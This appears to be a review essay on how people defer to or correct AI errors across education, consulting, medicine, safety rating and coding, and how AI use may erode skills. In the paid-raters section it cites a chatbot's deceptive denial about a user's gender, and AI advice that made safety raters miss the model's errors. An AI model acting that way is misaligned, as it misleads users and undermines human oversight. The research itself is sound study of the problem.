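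When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. But the plausible range in that case, −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

Teachers also left much of the error uncorrected when they thought a colleague had made it. They may have been reluctant to overrule anyone, or may have thought the checklist missed something that deserved credit. Nobody marked the same work without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion.

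The checklist made the correct mark almost obvious, since even someone who had never taught could have worked out that four correct answers out of five make an 8. The experiment therefore tests whether teachers are willing to overrule a mark, and it is weak evidence of whether they can find a mistake. It doesn't show that domain expertise fails to protect teachers when an error is hard to see.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign that the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so they may have been using the ratings to justify those marks.

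In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou says she was most surprised that the teachers' behaviour did not match their low opinion of AI. Radiologists have shown the same mismatch.

### Did confident teachers defer more?

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers under 51, those with a master's or doctorate, and those who rated their technological literacy highly were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The AI label increased the gap for harsh marks by 0.46, 0.44 and 0.49 points in these groups, respectively, and by 0.53 points among humanities teachers. The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. It did not vary significantly with years of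 teaching.

These figures measure how much the label changed each group's marking, not how well each group corrected the AI. Suppose confident teachers leave a gap of 1.1 after a colleague's mark and 1.6 after an AI's, while less confident teachers leave a gap of 1.6 after both. The label would affect only the confident teachers, but they would correct the AI as well as the others do and correct colleagues better. Identifying who is least likely to challenge the AI would require comparing the groups' gaps after AI marks.

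The public part of the experiment's preregistration, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), doesn't list the subgroup comparisons. It describes 600 teachers in two groups, one with a human as the first marker and one with an AI, and doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks. The registry withholds some information, so the researchers may have planned more than it shows. Unless they planned the subgroup comparisons, those results are best treated as exploratory. The paper compares teachers by at least nine traits, and with that many comparisons, some groups will probably look different by chance. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another also doesn't prove that the two groups differ. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the plausible ranges overlap.

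Even if the pattern is real, it may have little to do with AI. The teachers rated their literacy with technology in general on a scale from −5 to 5, and the median was 4, so many in the "low" group still thought they were good with technology. The survey asked separately about AI, and 48% of the teachers used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, while 26% had never tried them. But the paper's subgroups aren't based on those answers. The same researchers plan to compare teachers by previous AI use in a follow-up they registered in 2025, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*.

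### Tutors who overruled good advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied experience in the subject instead. They compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions something specific the student did and connects it to effort, so "good job" doesn't count.

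Everyone first took a short lesson on effective praise. They then judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with each of four versions of an AI aid based on GPT-4. One version gave only a verdict, and the others added written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers set the aid to be right 80% of the time. The AI-assisted figures below are averages across the four versions, calculated from the paper's results.

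| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors on cases the AI got wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors on cases the AI got wrong, with AI | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Errors on cases the AI got right, without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors on cases the AI got right, with AI | 18.1% | 10.8% |

The non-tutors followed the AI more often than the tutors did, whether it was right or wrong. Wrong advice raised the non-tutors' error rate by 26 points and the tutors' by 18. Right advice lowered it by about 12 points for the non-tutors and 7 for the tutors. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so following it more was the better policy. The non-tutors gained about 4 points overall and the tutors about 2, though that difference could be due to chance. Either group would have scored 80% by copying the AI every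 time.

Tutors and non-tutors have almost the same break-even accuracy, about 72% and 69% respectively. If the AI were right only 60% of the time and their habits stayed the same, both groups would lose about 3 points, though the tutors would lose very slightly less because they are more cautious.

Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors, perhaps because the lesson had taught everyone what they needed. So although Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts who under-relied on good advice, they seem to have had the confidence of experts without any greater skill at this task. They were less influenced than the non-tutors by both right and wrong advice. If they had been better at telling the two apart, they would have rejected more of the wrong advice while accepting as much of the right advice.

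The two groups also differed in other ways. The tutors were 22 years old on average and the non-tutors 39. People who regularly do online studies may also have learned to follow whatever help a task provides. The comparison doesn't account for AI familiarity either, so the tutors' caution could have come from experience with chatbots as much as from tutoring.

When the AI in this experiment was wrong, participants made errors on about 71% of cases if they saw only its verdict and about 77% if they also saw its written reasoning. When the AI was right, seeing the reasoning lowered their error rate from about 17% to 14%. Both effects were statistically significant across the four versions. This is more direct evidence than the medical experiments provided that a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive, although the reasoning also made right answers more persuasive. Highlighted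 phrases had no significant effect on the error rate in either case.

### Consultants trained to use GPT-4

When people learn to use AI on their own, the effects of familiarity are hard to separate from those of age, education and personality. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning some people to receive AI training. They ran the experiment in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4, then the most capable model available. In the part designed to make the AI fail, 373 consultants recommended which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth.

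The consultants had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what its figures meant. GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if someone simply pasted in the instructions and materials. A third of the consultants worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

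| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 did worse even though they had everything they needed to solve the case without it. Access to the tool lowered performance by about 14 points in the untrained group and about 24 in the trained group. The difference between the groups was significant only at the 10% level, so it is suggestive evidence that the training did harm. The results are stronger evidence that the training didn't give much protection, since they would be unlikely if it had a large benefit.

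The trained consultants also finished significantly sooner than the untrained ones. They may have become better at getting a finished answer from GPT-4, and so spent less time with the interview notes. The training taught them to use the tool effectively, which is different from teaching them to catch its mistakes. On separate product-development tasks that GPT-4 could do well, trained consultants produced slightly better work than untrained ones (5.9 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale), and both groups did much better than consultants without AI (4.4).

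Graders who didn't know the right answer thought recommendations written with AI were more coherent, even when they were wrong. So a manager who judges a junior consultant's report by how well it is argued could find AI-assisted mistakes harder to spot.

Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to be right, while openness to new technology made almost no difference. Both estimates combine consultants who had AI with those who didn't, so they don't show whom GPT-4 misled most. Most participants were also early in their careers, so the study provides little evidence about senior partners.

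The result depends on a single case, which the researchers tested and revised until it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Models have improved a lot since 2023, and the paper notes that a new model can bring any given task within reach, so the accuracy figures don't show how often consultants would be wrong with current AI. But a newer model's remaining mistakes would still appear alongside a lot of good work, as they did when these consultants stopped checking carefully enough.

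### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

The best-known claim about AI knowledge, that a little of it is dangerous, comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

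Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on a short quiz about AI and on how much they had heard about AI, used it, or programmed. In their model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time after AI advice. This rose to 25% for people with intermediate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

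The percentages don't measure over-reliance, however, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, and apparently about half were wrong. A group that accepted more of the good advice and no more of the bad would therefore look more biased on this measure. The best-informed people also changed their answers less often (16%) than the beginners (20%), so it isn't clear why the theory treats the lower rate as appropriate reliance and the higher one as aversion to AI.

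The 16% doesn't seem to describe anyone in the study, either. AI background was scored from 0 to 1, and the highest score was 0.86. Calculations from the paper's coefficients give a prediction of 16% for a perfect score of 1 and about 19% for a score of 0.86, which is almost the same as for people with no background. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions completely correctly. The study therefore has very little data on experts, though it has plenty on people who know a little about AI.

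Skill at the task had a separate effect. Participants who identified all five practice aeroplanes correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The difference probably reflects confidence as well as skill, since everyone saw their practice results as they went along.

One result suggested that AI knowledge helped. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the AI when it corrected a wrong first answer, and their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%. This result is about accepting good advice, though, and people can get better at that without getting better at rejecting bad advice.

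### AI literacy and self-assessment

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation depends on people misjudging what they know. AI literacy, an understanding of what AI systems can do and how they fail, might help people see when an answer they reached with AI needs checking. It might also make them overconfident, if they assume that knowing AI can fabricate answers means they will notice when it does.

Using AI a lot is no substitute for this kind of understanding. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links heavy or unreflective AI use to poorer self-monitoring and to confidence that matches accuracy less well. Struggling with a problem normally helps people notice that it is hard and prompts them to slow down and check. An instant, fluent answer removes that struggle, and the review suggests that novices are especially likely to accept such an answer without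 verifying it. But the link may exist partly because people who dislike checking their work use AI more.

Lessons in AI literacy have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 preprint that it cites, by Aru and others, reports that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Both findings could be right, because students might learn to use a chatbot more thoughtfully and still not know enough science to recognize a false answer. Similarly, the trained consultants at BCG knew more about using GPT-4, but not about what was in the interview notes.

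## The public and paid raters without specialist knowledge

The consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong brand had everything they needed to solve the case themselves, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a severe headache usually doesn't. Recent experiments suggest that people who know little about a subject accept wrong answers that they can't check. A separate problem is that they often fail to get right answers that the chatbot could have given them.

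### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can avoid an error by declining to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and gave some participants access to the model. Everyone could decline to answer.

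In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it. In another, where the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, like the AI summaries now shown above search results, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

Accuracy also fell. When no money depended on the answers, participants were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% of the time with it. The table combines these figures with the average rates of declining in the three experiments that reported accuracy.

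| Share of all questions, no money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28% | 9% |
| "I don't know" | 28% | 1% |
| Wrong | 44% | 90% |

Wrong answers roughly doubled, rising by 46 percentage points. About 27 of those points replaced "I don't know" answers, and about 19 replaced correct ones. A measure that counts only switches from right to wrong would miss more than half of the increase. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since someone who only guessed that a football shirt was red has little reason to stick with that answer.

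One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Participants who declined to answer presumably reported low confidence, but this explains little of the gap. Even if they had all reported zero confidence, the other participants in the group without AI would have averaged only about 36.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. Participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions to defeat the AI. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, so asking a chatbot about a film isn't foolish in general. A participant who had never seen the film was over-relying on the AI, but she wasn't ignoring any evidence. Her confidence of 76 out of 100 is harder to defend,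 and so is the decision of someone who did remember the film to give up the right answer. The researchers never tested an AI that was usually right, so they can't say whether people would be as reluctant to decline then.

### Finding out that an assistant is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant after using it for a while. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each had two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

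Participants answered 30 of these questions alone and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how persuasive it had become.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not significant. These participants couldn't tell that the wrong chatbot's answers were wrong, so they didn't learn to distrust it even after four wrong answers in a row.

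Experience with an AI tool gives a novice only limited help in catching its errors. A radiologist who uses the same software every day sees some of its mistakes herself. Someone who regularly asks a chatbot about tax or nutrition may never find out which answers were wrong, and so could use it for years without learning when to doubt it.

Having some knowledge, or at least a firm opinion, seemed to help. Across the experiments, the chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. In a separate comparison, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, so people may have trusted them less, or they may have argued less well.

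### Medical advice that doesn't get through

In those experiments the wrong answer was always on the screen, but in real use a person first has to describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied the whole process with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. One panel of doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and another had listed the relevant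 conditions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | About 45% | No significant difference from people using a model |

The 45% is an estimate from the reported odds, which were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among chatbot users. People with a chatbot were worse than people without one at working out what might be wrong, and no better at deciding where to go for help. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

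Most of the gap between the models and their users exists because people failed to get good advice or use it. The models named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

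The second loss occurred when participants left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. The chatbots mentioned at least one in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. They therefore chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

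Out of 100 people, about 95 could have got a relevant condition from the chatbot, about 69 did, and at most 35 wrote one down. So roughly 26 could have got a relevant condition but didn't, and at least 34 got one but didn't write it down. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because an answer counted as correct if it included a single relevant condition, and a chatbot that lists several possibilities has more chances to include one than a person who lists one or two.

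It is harder to say how many errors participants absorbed from the chatbots, because they didn't give an answer before the conversation that could be compared with their final one. The control group's better results suggest that the chatbots led some people away from the right answer, but the gap may be partly because chatbot users spent less time on reliable health websites. Absorbed errors could matter more for the level of care. The models alone chose the right level only 56% of the time, so a participant who always followed their advice would still have chosen wrongly in almost half of the scenarios.

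Some of the bad advice was dangerous, and a novice would have struggled to recognize it. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But a few participants handled errors well. One held back some information and used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake.

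The two kinds of failure need different remedies. More suspicion might have protected the person who was told to lie down, but it would not have helped someone who forgot to mention a symptom.

### Newer chatbots, without their users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and chatbots have improved greatly since then. Several newer tests have examined similar questions, with mixed results. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best model chose the right level of care 78% of the time, and the newer models were only slightly better than laypeople.

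*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a harder test, which used 60 cases written by clinicians. ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

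The chatbot worked alone in all of these tests, so they don't show whether the gap between chatbots and their users has narrowed, and better scores may not mean better results for patients. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did well in different scenarios than real people did. A newer chatbot might close much of the gap if it asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, but finding out requires an experiment with real users.

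### A loss hidden in the average

Some people without specialist knowledge are paid to check AI output. AI developers use their judgments to train models and to test the models' safety. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI assistance makes such raters better at the job. They recruited 416 people from a Prolific pool that does AI-related tasks and paid them $15 each for about an hour's work.

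The raters judged 3,957 items, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people rated each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human judgment. Three others rated it with the help of up to three possible answers from the AI model Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers sorted the items by whether Sonnet's own answer was right.

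| | Share of items | Raters correct without help | Raters correct with help | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet was right | 65.3% | 76% | 84% | +4.8 points |
| Sonnet was wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% | −5.6 points |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% | −0.8 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the raters did slightly better on the many items Sonnet got right and much worse on the fewer items it got wrong. The unassisted raters corrected about 500 of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors, while the assisted raters corrected about 280.

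These figures also fit the break-even formula. A gain of 7.3 points and a loss of 16.1 give a break-even accuracy of about 69%, slightly above Sonnet's accuracy of 65%.

A company that already has Sonnet's answer gains little from a rater who repeats it. Raters are useful mainly on the items Sonnet gets wrong, and assistance made them worse at those. For example, on detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, raters were right 89.7% of the time without help and 81.2% with it.

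Some of these judgments need little specialist knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the chatbot replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included a reason for calling it deceptive and a reason for calling it honest, and two of the three assisted raters decided it was honest.

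Raters often passed over a correct suggestion like this. On the deception test that this example came from, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. When raters picked from the list in these cases, they chose the right answer only 11% of the time. The interface showed the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, so raters couldn't follow its ranking. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were probably more convincing, or the wrong answer may have looked more plausible to begin with.

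A second kind of assistance had a similar effect. Gemini, Google's AI model, divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters were meant to answer where Gemini was unsure, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so they mostly reviewed its work.

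Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show random assignment. The groups may therefore have differed in skill or effort. But a group that was simply less able or less careful should have done worse on all the items, while the raters with help did better on the items the model got right and worse on those it got wrong.

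The sorting of items is also imperfect because, on two of the eight sets of questions, Sonnet could search the web when it answered for the benchmark but not when it advised raters. Raters may therefore have seen worse advice than the benchmark answer. On one of these sets, 300 factual questions, raters' accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's help. Without that set, the help would have raised overall accuracy by about one point, so the small overall loss is weak evidence about assistance in general.

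The paper shows what may happen to paid generalists. It doesn't compare novices with experts, so it doesn't show whether specialists would have kept more of their corrections.

### Whether paid participants care enough

Most of these participants had little reason to try hard. A wrong answer about a cartoon turtle had no consequences, and nobody in the medical experiment was ill. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, criticize AI research for using tasks without a realistic context and for testing too few of the systems' intended users. They also found that studies disagree about whether experts in a field show automation bias. Their survey is a good reason not to assume that professionals behave like online volunteers, but it doesn't show that professionals are less likely to over-trust AI.

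Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of stakes in three of their experiments. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They could gain or lose up to 60 cents, more than their base pay of 30 pence. Under these rules, it makes sense to answer only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
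|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, rules stated once | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| AI on request, rules repeated | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| AI shown automatically, rules repeated | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

People who had AI were right 5 to 7 percentage points more often when money was at stake. Those who could choose whether to consult it did so on about 4.5 to 5 of the six questions, compared with more than five when no money was at stake. In the two experiments that repeated the rules at every question, money made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI, so it seems to have changed how people used the AI and not just how hard they tried.

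The objection is partly right, because experiments without stakes exaggerate the harm. Having money at stake reduced the accuracy lost to AI by about a third in those two experiments and by about a tenth in the other, but most of the loss remained. In the first experiment in the table, participants with AI would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for those without it. Larger stakes might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that with these questions.

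Paid participants also respond to errors when they can see them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Participants then bid real money to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents.

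If people expected the tool to keep performing as it had, the two groups' bids should have differed by 20 cents, not 6, because a 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents. Both groups also bid less than those amounts, which looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their ability to do that, or disliked the risk of losing money. The students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, who took part for course credit, also became much more sceptical of a bad chatbot once they learned the correct answers, so indifference is unlikely to be the main reason that people without such feedback follow bad advice.

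High stakes don't always make people more independent either, as the Munich radiologists' fear of being sued suggests.

The objection is weakest for Shi and colleagues' raters, since judging AI output for modest pay is close to the real job. It is stronger for the medical experiment, because someone who is really ill would probably ask more questions and check more sources. But she would also be frightened and perhaps in pain, and still wouldn't know which symptoms mattered.

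## How AI use changes the skill of catching errors

The experiments so far treat skill as something people already have when they start using AI, but months or years of use can also change how skilled they are. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation can weaken skill. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, so the more reliable the automation is, the more out of practice operators will be when they have to act.

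Bainbridge's operator is an expert who loses a skill, a process researchers call deskilling. A novice may never acquire the skill, because the AI does the work she would have learned from. A learner can also pick up the AI's mistakes and keep making them when working without it. Most studies of these problems measure how well people work without the AI afterward, which isn't quite the same as measuring how well they catch its errors.

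### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI gets in the way of learning. The 52 participants all programmed in Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

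The programmers who had AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI developer where Tamkin works. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find an error in code and work out its cause. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI, who ran into more errors during the tasks, learned this by making and fixing errors. But they didn't originally plan to compare question types, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

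The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior engineers. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so general expertise doesn't seem to have prevented the AI group's lower scores.

The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six styles.

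| How programmers used the AI | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

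The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Those who asked only about concepts averaged 22 minutes, not much longer than the 19.5 minutes for those who had the AI write everything.

However, the programmers chose how they used the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway. The groups were also tiny. The experiment shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but only suggests that asking for explanations prevents this.

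Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss of skill with coding agents than with chat assistants, because people learn something from working out what to ask and agents need fewer instructions. They didn't test this.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Much shorter use can also lower people's performance afterwards. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two with fraction problems and one with reading-comprehension questions. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the right answers, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question, and there was no penalty for wrong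 answers, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Last three questions, without AI | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. This removed about 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping problems was no longer significant. The loss of performance is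 therefore better established than the loss of persistence, although both were significant in the reading experiment.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This resembles the pattern among the programmers. However, people who had the AI and didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. They can't have learned anything from an AI they didn't use, so part of the difference between styles of use probably comes from the kind of person who chooses each one.

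The group without AI had also just worked through 11 problems alone, so the others may have missed that practice rather than lost any skill they already had. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect could have faded by the next day.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

Learning something false may be harder to remedy than missing practice, because the student may not know she needs to correct it. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) tested whether people pick up an AI's errors and keep them. They asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease, "Lindsay syndrome", from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For some students, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the rest it was positive if most were light.

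After some practice, the students judged 60 samples. A random half of the students saw advice from a supposed AI, which was right on 50 samples and wrong on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light. Both groups then judged 25 new samples without any advice. Nobody was told the right answers at either stage.

| | Had AI at first | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 40/60 samples, first stage | 35% | 1% |
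| Errors on the 40/60 samples, after the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| Gave the answer matching the AI's error on evenly split samples | 76% | 39% |

Students kept making these errors without the AI, about three-quarters as many as they had made with it, even though the control group's results show that the samples were easy.

The last row suggests that the students had learned a false rule. For some of them, mostly dark cells meant a positive sample. The AI labelled their samples positive when 40% of the cells were dark but negative when 30% were, so its answers fit a consistent but wrong rule that a sample needs only about 40% dark cells to be positive. A student who had learned this rule would also label an evenly split sample positive, although the AI had never shown her one. The researchers had told the students the correct rule, so the AI's examples seem to have overridden an explicit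 instruction.

Students who made more of these errors also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate. If a medical school asked its students whether a tool was teaching them well, the students the tool had misled most could therefore give the most favourable answers.

The task needed no medical knowledge, and the experiment included no experienced doctors for comparison. The second stage followed straight after the first, so the experiment doesn't show how long such errors last. In a hospital, a supervisor or a laboratory result would correct some of them. Still, members of the public behaved similarly in an earlier version of the experiment, so the effect isn't limited to these students.

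### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

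The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused the fall, three months of part-time use was enough to affect very experienced doctors. But no group of centres went without AI over the same period, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of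 the patients had come for an examination, so they couldn't fully account for differences between the two groups of patients.

Examinations with AI also had a lower detection rate than before, at 25.3%, though this difference could be due to chance. AI usually raises detection in randomized trials, so a lower rate even with its help could mean that the doctors' skill had fallen a lot, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

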